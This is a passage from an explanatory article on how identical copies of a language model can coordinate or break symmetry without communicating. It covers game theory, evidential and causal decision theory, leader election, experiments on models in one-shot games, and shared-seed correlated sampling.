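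### Three sources of matching behaviour

When two instances do the same thing, there are at least three possible explanations, and a different change would disrupt each:

| Source of the match | Example | A change that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A common signal | Both contexts contain a 7, and both instances go to room 7 | Put a different number in one context |
| A common rule | Both pick the first room on the same list, without thinking about each other | Change one instance's weights |
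| Choices that are evidence about each other | An instance picks the first room because it expects a copy that reasons as it does to pick it too | Tell the instance that the other is not a copy |

A shared signal, a common rule, and evidence about a copy's choice often occur together. Instances can't use a shared number to coordinate without a common rule for reading it, and one instance's choice is evidence about a copy's choice because the same procedure produces both. But a common rule makes instances match even if none of them knows about it, while the evidence affects what an instance does only if the instance takes it into account.

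In a game about meeting in a room, all three lead to the same behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma separates them.

### Why no signal produces cooperation

Spohn uses these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. In general, action $b_i$ strictly dominates $a_i$ if $u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other players' actions.

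No player ever takes a strictly dominated action in a correlated equilibrium. To prove this, move everything in the obedience condition to one side:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

If $b_i$ strictly dominates $a_i$, every bracket is negative. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the sum can reach zero only if every $p(a_i, a_{-i})$ is zero, which means the device never recommends $a_i$. If a mixture of actions dominates $a_i$, the same proof works with the sum of the obedience inequalities for those actions, each multiplied by the action's weight in the mixture.

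In the table above, every bracket for "cooperate" is −1, so the left side is minus the probability that the player hears "cooperate". That probability must be zero, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium for any device, whether its signals are public or private. Treating unknown weights as a random state doesn't change this, because the proof doesn't depend on what the states are.

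Aumann discusses a version in which a lone defector gets 6 instead of 3. A fair coin that decides who defects would then give each player 3 on average, more than the 2 each gets from mutual cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate would get 1 by defecting and 0 by obeying, so the arrangement fails.

Yet copies sometimes cooperate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and most did better than mutual defection when told they were facing the same model. A signal cannot explain this if the instances follow it only when doing so improves their own payoff.

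A common rule can produce cooperation without either copy needing a reason. If training has produced weights that make an instance cooperate in this context, both copies cooperate. A model that had learned to be nice to everyone would also cooperate, so a cooperative answer doesn't show how an instance regards its copy. A common rule doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two copies that always defect also share a rule.

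### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought the match itself gave players a reason to cooperate. In 1983 he named this reasoning *superrationality*. A superrational player assumes that the problem has one rational answer and that every other superrational player will find it. Two such players will therefore give the same answer, and since 2 is better than 1, that answer must be to cooperate.

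Hofstadter denied that superrationality means one player's choice influences the other's. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he calls the principle "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal". This claim takes a good deal of faith when applied to people, but it comes close to describing how two instances with the same weights and context work.

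*On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017) explains that a superrational player in a symmetric game considers only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players take the same action. In Aumann's version of Chicken, superrational drivers would both yield and get 6 each, compared with 5.25 each in the best correlated equilibrium. Fourny (2017) proved that superrational outcomes in symmetric games also meet two conditions that Halpern and Pass derived for players who regard their strategies as counterfactually linked.

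Instances share a rule but usually not their sampler's random draws, so a superrational instance could also consider rules that randomize. With Spohn's payoffs this makes no difference: if both cooperate with probability $q$, each expects $1 + q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. In Aumann's version, where a lone defector gets 6, each expects

$$2q^2 + 6q(1-q) + (1-q)^2 = 1 + 4q - 3q^2.$$

This peaks at $q = 2/3$, where each instance gets 7/3, or about 2.33. Cooperating for certain gives only 2.

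The philosopher Lawrence Davis proposed an older form of the argument in 1977, based on the *mirror principle* that players in the same situation act in the same way. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because mutual defection also satisfies the principle. To derive cooperation from it, one needs a theory of rational choice that lets a player count the match between the players' actions as a reason.

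### Evidential and logical reasons to cooperate

*Evidential decision theory* is one such theory. An evidential reasoner picks the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Let $x$ be the probability that the other instance cooperates given that this one does, and $y$ the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $2x$, and defecting has an expected payoff of $3y + (1-y) = 1 + 2y$. An evidential reasoner cooperates if

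$$x - y > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For perfect copies in the same context, $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so the condition holds. If the other instance matches this one's choice with probability $r$, whichever choice that is, the condition becomes $r > 3/4$.

A high *agreement rate*, the probability that two independent instances give the same answer, is not enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate. Suppose an instance knows that its weights make each copy cooperate with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Two copies then agree in 90.5% of cases. But the instance learns nothing new about the other's choice from its own, so $x$ and $y$ are both 0.95 and an evidential reasoner would defect.

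Now suppose the instance doesn't know whether copies cooperate 95% or 5% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. The agreement rate is still 90.5%, but now the instance's own choice is strong evidence of which rule the copies follow, so $x = 0.905$, $y = 0.095$, and it cooperates. Not knowing the weights can therefore change what an evidential reasoner chooses, although it can't make cooperation a correlated equilibrium.

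A *logical* account avoids this dependence on ignorance. *Hofstadter's Superrationality* connects Hofstadter's idea with timeless decision theory, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, an agent is a decision routine that other agents can reason about, and it should choose as if it were setting the routine's output everywhere the routine runs. Similarly, two calculators working out 7 × 8 should both show 56, even though neither influences the other. An instance deciding about a copy would look for the output of their shared procedure that leads to the best result, and would cooperate because "cooperate" gives 2 and "defect" gives 1. It would reason the same way even if it knew its weights well.

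The two theories also disagree about correlations that don't come from a shared procedure. If two unrelated programs happened to have matched in the past, an evidential reasoner could count that record as a reason to cooperate. On the logical account, the record would matter only if the programs were running, in some relevant sense, the same procedure. There is no need to define "the same procedure" for instances with identical weights and contexts, but a definition is needed once their contexts differ.

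### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

Wolfgang Spohn turned evidence of this kind into an equilibrium concept. In a *dependency equilibrium*, each player maximizes expected payoff given what the player's own action implies about the others. For every action $a_i$ that player $i$ takes with positive probability, and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid a_i)\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid b_i)\, u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

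The obedience condition, written in the same form, has $p(a_{-i} \mid a_i)$ on both sides, because a player who considers disobeying the mediator keeps the beliefs about the others that the recommendation implied. In a dependency equilibrium, those beliefs change with the action the player is considering.

However, $p(a_{-i} \mid b_i)$ is undefined if player $i$ never takes $b_i$. Spohn therefore calls a distribution $p$ a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability converges to $p$, and the inequality holds in the limit.

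Mutual cooperation passes this test. One distribution that shows this gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection, $\varepsilon^2$ to each outcome in which only one player defects, and the rest to mutual cooperation. A player who cooperates is nearly certain that the other does too, so the expected payoff from cooperating approaches 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If a player defects, the chance that the other has also defected is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2) = 1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the expected payoff from defecting approaches 1.

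Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium, and a family of others lies between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If each player cooperates with probability $x$, there is a symmetric dependency equilibrium in which one player cooperates with probability $(1+x)/2$ when the other cooperates and $x/2$ when the other defects. The difference between these probabilities is always 1/2, the value at which an evidential reasoner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Each player's expected payoff is $1 + x$.

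The weakness of dependency equilibrium is that it allows so many outcomes. Spohn and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. In one family of dependency equilibria, the players always differ. Each believes that switching would be evidence that the other had switched too, so neither sees anything to gain. Under this definition, cooperation between copies can be rational, but it doesn't follow that copies will cooperate. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a narrower concept, in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on one another. That might suit a game in which only some of the players are copies.

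In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They give copies of one base model as an example of agents whose choices are informative about each other. They prove that the idealized agents approach a subjective equilibrium related to Spohn's if their initial hypotheses include the true description of their world. This condition is demanding, and the proof does not show that today's language models meet it.

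### The causal decision theorist's reply

Spohn put his idea aside for years because he doubted it made sense. If each player's choice depends on the other's, the two choices seem to form a causal loop. His solution is that correlated events may have a common cause. In the original story, the two criminals had long worked together before the police put them in separate cells, and that history may have shaped how both of them think. With copies of a model, the common cause is known, because both got their weights from the same training.

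*Causal decision theorists* can accept all of this and still defect. In their view, a rational agent compares what its possible actions would cause. An instance's cooperation may be evidence that a copy on another machine will cooperate, but it can't change what the copy does. If the copy cooperates with probability $z$, cooperating brings $2z$ and defecting brings $1 + 2z$, which is higher for every $z$. Causal decision theorists treat a choice as an *intervention*, which an agent should evaluate as if it were cut off from its own causes, so the common cause of the two choices drops out of the calculation.

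The dispute is the same as in *Newcomb's problem*, where you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential reasoners take only the closed box, while causal reasoners take both because their choice can't change what is already inside. In a 2020 survey that Spohn and colleagues cite, 39% of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking both.

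An evidential reasoner can point out that two evidential copies get 2 each and two causal copies get 1 each. The causal reasoner answers that no player chooses which kind of copy the other is. Spohn's defence is vulnerable because he grants that the players are free to break their entanglement, in which case they defect, and a causal reasoner will ask why a rational player wouldn't break it. But Frahm (2016) argues in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict* that correlated equilibrium follows from rationality only if one assumes that players choose independently, and that assumption is in doubt for two copies.

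The two camps can agree on what the developer who trains the model should do. The developer's decision causes both instances to act as they do, so a causal decision theorist who wanted either of them to do well would train both to cooperate. Copies can therefore cooperate because they share a rule that someone chose for causal reasons, even if neither instance treats its own choice as evidence of the other's.

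### When the copies read different contexts

So far both copies have read the same text. In practice one may be working for a buyer and the other for a seller, with different documents and instructions. They still share $\pi_w$, but they apply it to different inputs. From the point of view of instance $i$, the probability that instance $j$ takes action $a_j$ is

$$\sum_{c_j} P(c_j \mid c_i)\, \pi_w(a_j \mid c_j).$$

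Identical weights help only with the last factor. The instance also needs to know, or guess, what the other has read.

An instance that predicts another's choice by working out what it would do in the other's place still uses its own context, plus a description of the other's situation. That description may leave out something that matters. For example, it may mention that the other context holds 300 pages of contracts without including their contents. The prediction is more accurate when the differences between the contexts don't affect the choice, such as a different user's name in an otherwise identical task. Random sampling adds some error in either case.

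An instance's own choice also becomes weaker evidence of what its counterpart will do. Suppose an instance in a prisoner's dilemma has read that its counterpart is a copy, and believes there is a probability $m$ that the counterpart has read the same. Copies that have not read it always defect. If the informed copies all choose alike, the expected payoff is $2m$ for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so an evidential reasoner cooperates only if $m$ is more than 1/2. Although the weights are identical, the choice depends on how likely the other instance is to face the same question. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends Spohn's definition of *dependency equilibrium* to games in which the players have different information.

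Self-prediction can also mislead two copies when both use it. Suppose they must meet in one of ten numbered rooms, and their rule is to pick the first on the list. One context lists the rooms from 1 to 10 and the other from 10 to 1. If neither instance knows the orders differ, they go to rooms 1 and 10 and miss each other. If both know, each may expect to find the other in the first room on the other's list. The first instance then goes to room 10 and the second to room 1, and they miss each other again because neither predicted that the other would make the same correction. A rule such as "go to the lowest-numbered room" would bring them together, because it gives the same answer whatever the order of the list.

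## When copies must act differently

If four instances of one model read the same text and their samplers add no randomness, all four give the same answer. They can therefore meet in the same room, but they will also choose the same job, so they can't divide up work, take turns or spread out over several servers. Giving all four the same extra information doesn't help.

### Identical processors cannot choose a leader

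Computer scientists studied this problem in networks of identical machines decades before language models existed. In 1980 Dana Angluin considered processors that all run the same program and have no names or serial numbers. She asked whether they could elect a leader, meaning that exactly one of them ends up in a "leader" state. No deterministic program can guarantee this on a ring, where each processor exchanges messages with its neighbours.

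The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof that processors working in step cannot elect a single leader if they all start in the same state. Processors whose states match at the start of a round send and receive the same messages and do the same computation, so their states still match at the end. If one processor ever declares itself the leader, they all do. Kowalski, Krysta and Kutten (2025) explain in *What Is the Minimum Number of Random Bits Required for Computability* that the result also holds for networks in which every processor has a link to every other.

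The processors can choose a leader if they differ from the start or use randomness. If each has its own identifying number, the one with the highest number can lead. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, instead gave each processor its own random number generator. In their simplest algorithm, the processors know the size of the ring. In each phase, each of the $a$ processors still eligible to lead becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$. Every candidate sends a token around the ring, so all the processors can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain eligible in the next phase, and if there are none, all the eligible processors try again. In large rings, the algorithm takes about 2.44 phases on average.

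This algorithm needs messages as well as randomness, because the processors must find out whether the tie is broken and try again if it isn't. Instances that cannot communicate get one attempt and don't learn how the others chose. Kowalski and colleagues proved that one random bit per processor is enough to elect a leader with high probability, but their processors also exchange messages. Without messages, even unlimited private random bits may not be enough.

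### Four instances and four tasks

Suppose four instances of one model must carry out tasks A, B, C and D. They choose once, at the same time and without exchanging messages, and they succeed only if each takes a different task.

If each instance picks a task uniformly at random, there are $4^4 = 256$ equally likely combinations. The tasks are all different in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ of them, so the instances succeed with probability 24/256, or about 9.4%. On average they cover about 2.7 of the four tasks.

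No other way of randomizing does better if all four instances use it. Let $p_A$, $p_B$, $p_C$ and $p_D$ be the probabilities with which each instance picks the four tasks. The probability of success is $24\,p_A p_B p_C p_D$, which is highest when all four probabilities are 1/4. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version. If $N$ instances choose independently from the same distribution over $K$ options, with $K \ge N$, the probability that they all choose differently is at most

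$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{K}\right).$$

This limit depends only on the number of instances and the number of options, so a better model, a cleverer prompt or a higher temperature cannot raise it while nothing distinguishes the instances. It falls quickly as the two numbers grow together. *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem* (Alpern and Reyniers, 2002) gives the formula $n!/n^n$ for $n$ agents and $n$ places, which is about one in 2,756 when $n$ is ten.

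**A shared draw.** Suppose all four contexts contain the same random number, and the instances have a rule that turns the number into a task. They all take the same task and leave the other three undone, so they always fail. Even if the draw is a complete list of assignments, such as "C, A, D, B", an instance that doesn't know its place in the list can't tell which task is its own. If the instances also randomize separately after reading the draw, their chance of success is still at most 9.4%.

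**Known roles.** If each context also contains a different number from 1 to 4, the instances can succeed every time by following the convention that instance $i$ takes the $i$-th task on the list. Alpern and Reyniers remark that with distinguishable agents and distinguishable places "the problem disappears", as in a company car park where each space bears its user's name. The instances must all have different numbers, agree on the order of the tasks, and follow the same convention. A shared draw can then make the division fairer by rotating the tasks.

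**A private random number.** Suppose instead that each context contains its own random number between 1 and a million, drawn independently. The four numbers will almost certainly be different. If every instance could see all four, they could divide the tasks by rank, with the instance that has the lowest number taking task A, the next lowest task B, and so on. But an instance that sees only its own number can't determine its rank. For example, an instance that sees 100,000 has the lowest number with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

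Each instance could guess its rank from its own number, choosing task A if the number is in the lowest quarter of the range, task B if it is in the next quarter, and so on. Because the numbers are independent, this is equivalent to choosing tasks uniformly at random, and it succeeds 9.4% of the time. No other shared rule can succeed more often, so a private random number is no more useful to an instance than the randomness its sampler already provides.

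If someone instead shuffled four cards numbered 1 to 4 and dealt one to each instance, the instances would always succeed. Each would still see a single random number, but an instance that holds the 3 would know that no other instance does. The dealer is a correlation device, and the cards are private signals that serve as roles.

Alpern and Reyniers study agents who try to spread out, one to a place, and can try again after seeing how many of them are at each place. With three agents and three places, choosing at random every time takes 3.5 further rounds on average after a random start. The best shared strategy takes 1.625. Under it, agents who are alone at a place stay there, and the others choose at random among the remaining places. The first round gives the agents different histories, which then work as roles. Numbering the places does not make a three-agent team any faster if the agents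 have no numbers.

### Why one copy can't fix the problem alone

In the four-task example, if three instances choose uniformly at random, the fourth can't improve the odds of covering every task by reasoning about their choices. Whichever task it takes, the others cover the remaining three with probability 6/64, which is again 9.4%.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that whenever players have the same payoff and interchangeable positions, the best rule for them all to share is a Nash equilibrium. In their example, two identical self-driving taxis can each make one of two trips. The team gets 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same one. The best shared rule is a fair coin toss, which gives the team 1.5 on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the team averages 1.5 whichever trip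 the other makes, so the coin toss is a Nash equilibrium, although assigning the taxis different trips would give the team 2. They expect this kind of symmetry to be common when AI systems use the same source code or learned parameters.

Sometimes identical agents do best if they don't try to divide the work. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots with three actions. If all ten choose the first action, the team gets 1. If exactly one robot chooses the second action and the other nine choose the third, the team gets slightly more than 1. For any other combination, the team gets 0. Robots that share one rule and randomize separately can reach the higher reward at most 39% of the time, so they should all take the first action.

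Random choice works much better when an approximate split is good enough. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 instances of GPT-5.4 mini (the March 17, 2026 snapshot) choose between two roads every round. Travel time on each road rose with the share of drivers using it. Everyone's trip would take 60 minutes with an even split, and the average would be 60.8 minutes with independent coin tosses. When the instances learned which road had been less crowded the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of the instances took the road that had been more crowded, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any driver in that majority could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

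The instances in that experiment had slightly different contexts, including their own travel histories, but it took larger differences to spread them out. In groups of 20 where most instances saw only the previous day's travel times, giving five instances a warning cut the average travel time from 71 minutes to 65.

### Thirteen models in games without communication

In August 2026, Sinishaw and colleagues released the broadest test of what copies can do without communicating. It covers two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 models with downloadable weights. The downloadable models have 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, 3 and 4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 series. The models played about 53,000 one-round games, and each instance was told that the others were running the same model.

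In the two-player games, each instance saw the payoff table and had to maximize its own reward. It replied with a probability for each of its actions. Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the expected payoffs from these probabilities. They rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option wouldn't look like coordination. The scored games were of seven types, with between two and ten actions.

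Their score compares the combined payoff $a$ with three reference points: the worst symmetric equilibrium $N$, the best possible outcome $O$ and the worst possible outcome $W$. In a symmetric equilibrium, players in identical positions use the same strategy. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N,\end{cases}$$

so 0 matches the baseline, 1 is the best outcome and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as strong in four of them and weaker in the other three:

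| Type of game | Best combined outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | Models with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | The best came close to the hosted models |
| Stag hunt | Both take a risk that pays if shared | 0.86 to 1.00 | Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B at 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Public goods | Both pay to contribute | 0.47 to 0.60 | Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B at 0.7 to 0.9 |
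| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 0.47 to 0.60 | Most at 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Battle of the sexes | Same action, though each prefers a different one | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, down to −0.88 for Gemma 4 e4B |
| Chicken | Depends on the payoffs | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, most near zero |
| Anti-coordination | Different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 9B below −0.5 |

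Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that copies can use their shared identity to match each other, but tend to duplicate each other when they need to differ. Among the models with downloadable weights, the larger ones did not consistently beat the smaller ones. The number of actions made little difference either.

A positive score means that a model beat the worst symmetric equilibrium, which it can do without beating every Nash equilibrium. If two players have to choose the same room out of ten equally good ones, the worst symmetric equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Always meeting in room 1 would score 1, but that is also a Nash equilibrium. The best outcomes in stag hunt, battle of the sexes and anti-coordination are Nash equilibria too. A high score in these games shows that the copies found a good equilibrium, which is a smaller achievement than the paper's title suggests.

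In the prisoner's dilemma, a positive score does beat the only Nash equilibrium. With Spohn's payoffs, if both instances cooperate with the same probability, the score is that probability. Sinishaw and colleagues used other payoffs, but on this scale GPT-5.6 Luna cooperated about half the time. Instances that ignored the payoffs and chose at random would score 0.5, so the middling scores of the smaller models are weak evidence of superrational reasoning. Sinishaw and colleagues also don't report a comparison in which the instances weren't told they faced the same model.

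Copies may score high in Chicken without acting differently from each other. With Aumann's payoffs, the baseline is the mixed equilibrium and the best outcome is for both drivers to yield. Two copies that always yield would score 1, while the best correlated equilibrium would score 0.44. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.76 in Chicken and below −0.5 in anti-coordination, as one would expect if the copies usually made the same choice.

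The anti-coordination scores bear on symmetry breaking, and the hosted models' scores look too high for instances without distinct roles. In the simplest version of the game, both players get 1 if their actions differ and nothing if they match. With two actions, instances that have identical contexts and choose independently will differ at most half the time on average. The baseline, in which both players toss a coin, also has them differ half the time, so identical instances cannot score above zero on average. The same is true with more actions. To score 0.86 with two actions, the instances would have to differ in 93% of games.

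Something probably distinguished the hosted instances from each other. The paper describes querying them "as Players 1 and 2", and if those labels appeared in the prompt, each instance had a role. But the paper does not print the prompt, and its discussion attributes the failures to the lack of any "player index to break the tie". In battle of the sexes, at least, an instance must know which payoffs are its own. A different order of options in the two contexts could also have separated the instances, as could anti-coordination payoffs less even than in the simple version. If the player labels were visible, the hosted models had a common rule for using them and several smaller models did not. The results would then be evidence about roles and conventions, not evidence that copies can break a tie when nothing distinguishes them.

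**Teams.** Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games between two teams of two or three instances each. A team's result depended only on how many of its members chose each action. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best overall. Every model beat the baseline in threshold games, where both teams are rewarded only if enough members of each choose a particular action. Most did worse than the baseline in coordination and congestion games. With three actions, nearly all scores fell below zero, and only those two models scored clearly above zero, again in the threshold game (0.24 and 0.21).

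The hosted models did not play the team games because running them would have cost too much. The fall in scores therefore shows that small models have trouble with teams, but there are no team results to compare with the strongest two-player results.

### A role needs a rule

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of a role by changing only the words that told two instances apart. Both were copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2026. They had ten steps to collect eight targets, and could collect a target only if exactly one of them selected it. Both could see what had happened at earlier steps. Their prompts also contained a reasoning template, which had them work out from the scene whether to split up or converge, and then divide the targets by role. The table gives the share of 150 episodes in which they collected everything:

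| What told the instances apart | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| The labels Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A single bit that differed between the instances took them from almost certain failure to almost certain success, and randomness worked much less well. When the task instead required both to select the same target, they succeeded in every episode, with or without labels.

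The labels did not work by themselves. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning template and set the temperature to 0, the instances never completed the task, even when they were labeled Leader and Follower. The labels named the instances but didn't assign them targets, so both went for the most obvious target, collided, and then made the same correction.

Prompting the instances to predict each other helped only partly. Their predictions were over 90% accurate when the instances had to meet, but only about 30% when they had to split up. The two copies with reversed room lists had the same problem.

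A difference in list order can also act as an accidental role. With a simple prompt and no template, the instances collected all the targets in 40.7% of episodes when both saw them in the same order. When one instance saw the list in reverse, this rose to 94.7%, because they started from opposite ends. But when the task was to select the same target, reversing one list cut their success from 96.7% to zero. With the template, they succeeded in 99.3% of episodes on the first task and 93.3% on the second, because they could sort the targets by name and then use their roles.

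Roles can also fail when the instances only believe they share a rule. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. The player who sees the animal can switch on a light as a free signal, or pay 5 to reveal the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. Since the players have not agreed whether the light means cat or dog, the safe choice is to reveal the animal and finish with 5.

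GPT-5.2 chose to reveal a dog about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told the model that its partner was an identical instance with a different role, the figure dropped to about 5%. It switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. For two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, the rate of revealing a dog fell from over 95% to about 50%. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and could coordinate with itself, because its weights supplied a convention that the other models only assumed they had.

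## Shared random seeds

If four instances of a model choose independently and at random among four tasks, they each take a different task about 9.4% of the time. If their contexts are identical and their samplers start from the same seed, they all take the same task, because the same draws applied to the same probabilities give the same choice. A shared seed therefore helps when the instances need to match. Two instances that each pick one of ten rooms at random meet 10% of the time with separate seeds and every time with a shared one. They do so without deciding to coordinate or having any information about the seed.

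### Hidden seeds and visible draws

A developer can give several instances the same random number in two ways. One is to put it in their contexts, where they can read it, reason about it and use it according to a convention. For example, one prompt in *String Seed of Thought* (2025) includes a random string and an instruction to base random choices on it. The other is to use the number as the sampler seed, which affects what the instances write but isn't visible to them.

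Only the shared draw is a signal in Aumann's sense, because an instance can't have a rule for a number it never reads. A shared sampler seed correlates the instances' actions by another route. Let $r$ stand for the random draws that the seed produces, and let $f$ be the procedure by which the sampler turns probabilities and draws into an action. The joint distribution of actions is then

$$p(a) = \sum_c P(c) \sum_r P(r) \prod_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(\pi_w(\cdot \mid c_i),\, r) = a_i\bigr],$$

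where the bracket counts as 1 if the sampler picks $a_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each instance still takes every action with the probability that its weights and context determine. The seed changes only which actions occur together.

A shared random seed does not always produce a correlated equilibrium. In Aumann's version of Chicken, suppose two instances with identical contexts each yield with probability 2/3, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. With separate seeds they average 14/3, or about 4.67 each. With a shared seed they always make the same choice, so they both yield two thirds of the time and both dare the rest of the time, for an average of 4 each. If a mediator recommended this pattern, an instance told to dare would know that the other was about to dare too and would yield instead, which violates the obedience condition.

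### How often two samples can match

Instances rarely have the same context. One may have a different user or role, which changes its probabilities a little or a lot. Computer scientists study how often a shared seed still produces agreement in a problem called *correlated sampling*. Alice draws an item from a distribution $P$ and Bob draws one from $Q$. They share random numbers but can't communicate, and they want to draw the same item as often as possible. Each must still draw every item with the probability their own distribution gives it.

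The answer depends on the *total variation distance* between the distributions,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = 1 - \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i).$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no item in common.

No method can make the two samples match with a probability above $1-D$. Alice draws item $i$ with probability $p_i$ and Bob draws it with probability $q_i$, so the probability that both draw it is at most $\min(p_i, q_i)$. Adding these minimums over all items gives $1-D$. Alice and Bob can reach this maximum if they communicate. Alice tells Bob her item $i$ and her distribution, and he keeps the same item with probability $\min(1, q_i/p_i)$. If he rejects it, he draws from the items $j$ with $q_j > p_j$, with probability proportional to $q_j - p_j$.

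Without communication, shared random numbers still guarantee a match with probability at least

$$\frac{1-D}{1+D}.$$

For $D = 0.1$, the ceiling is 90% and the guarantee is about 82%. For $D = 0.5$, they are 50% and 33%. Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe (2019) show in *Communication for Generating Correlation* that the parties disagree at most twice as often as they would if both knew both distributions. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of items. By contrast, if Alice and Bob draw independently and uniformly from 1,000 items, they match only once in 1,000 tries on average, even though $D$ is zero.

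The weighted MinHash protocol meets the guarantee by a method like throwing darts. Alice and Bob each have a board with one strip of length 1 for every item. Alice shades the first $p_i$ of strip $i$ on her board, and Bob shades the first $q_i$ on his. The shared random numbers fix where the darts land, so every dart hits both boards in the same place. Each takes as their sample the first item whose shaded part a dart hits on their own board. The two shaded regions overlap along a total length of $1-D$ and together cover $1+D$. The first dart to hit either region therefore hits both with probability $(1-D)/(1+D)$, and then the samples match.

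*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2025) illustrates this with three items. Alice's probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob's are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so $D$ is 1/3, the ceiling is 2/3 and the guarantee is 1/2. If they draw independently, they match with probability $1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3$.

With weighted MinHash, the first dart to hit either shaded region hits both with probability 1/2, and Alice and Bob then pick the same item. It hits only Alice's region with probability 1/4, split equally between items 1 and 2, and Bob then goes on to pick the same item as Alice with probability 1/3. The remaining 1/4 of the time, it hits only Bob's region, on item 3, which Alice can never pick. They therefore pick the same item with probability 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12.

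### Gumbel sampling

Daliri and colleagues show that another protocol, Gumbel sampling, always does at least as well as weighted MinHash and usually does better. It has three steps:

1. For each item $i$, Alice and Bob read the same random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and compute $E_i = -\ln u_i$.
2. Alice divides each $E_i$ by her probability $p_i$, and Bob divides it by his probability $q_i$.
3. Each takes the item with the smallest result.

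Suppose the shared numbers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so the values of $E_i$ are about 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22. Alice's results for the first two items are 1.39 and 0.21, and she can't pick the third. Bob's results are 2.08, 0.32 and 0.67. Both take item 2 because it has the smallest result for each of them.

The method gives each item the right probability because $E_i/p_i$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_i$, and the smallest of several independent exponential variables is number $i$ with a probability proportional to its rate. (Programmers often use an equivalent form, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and takes the largest sum.)

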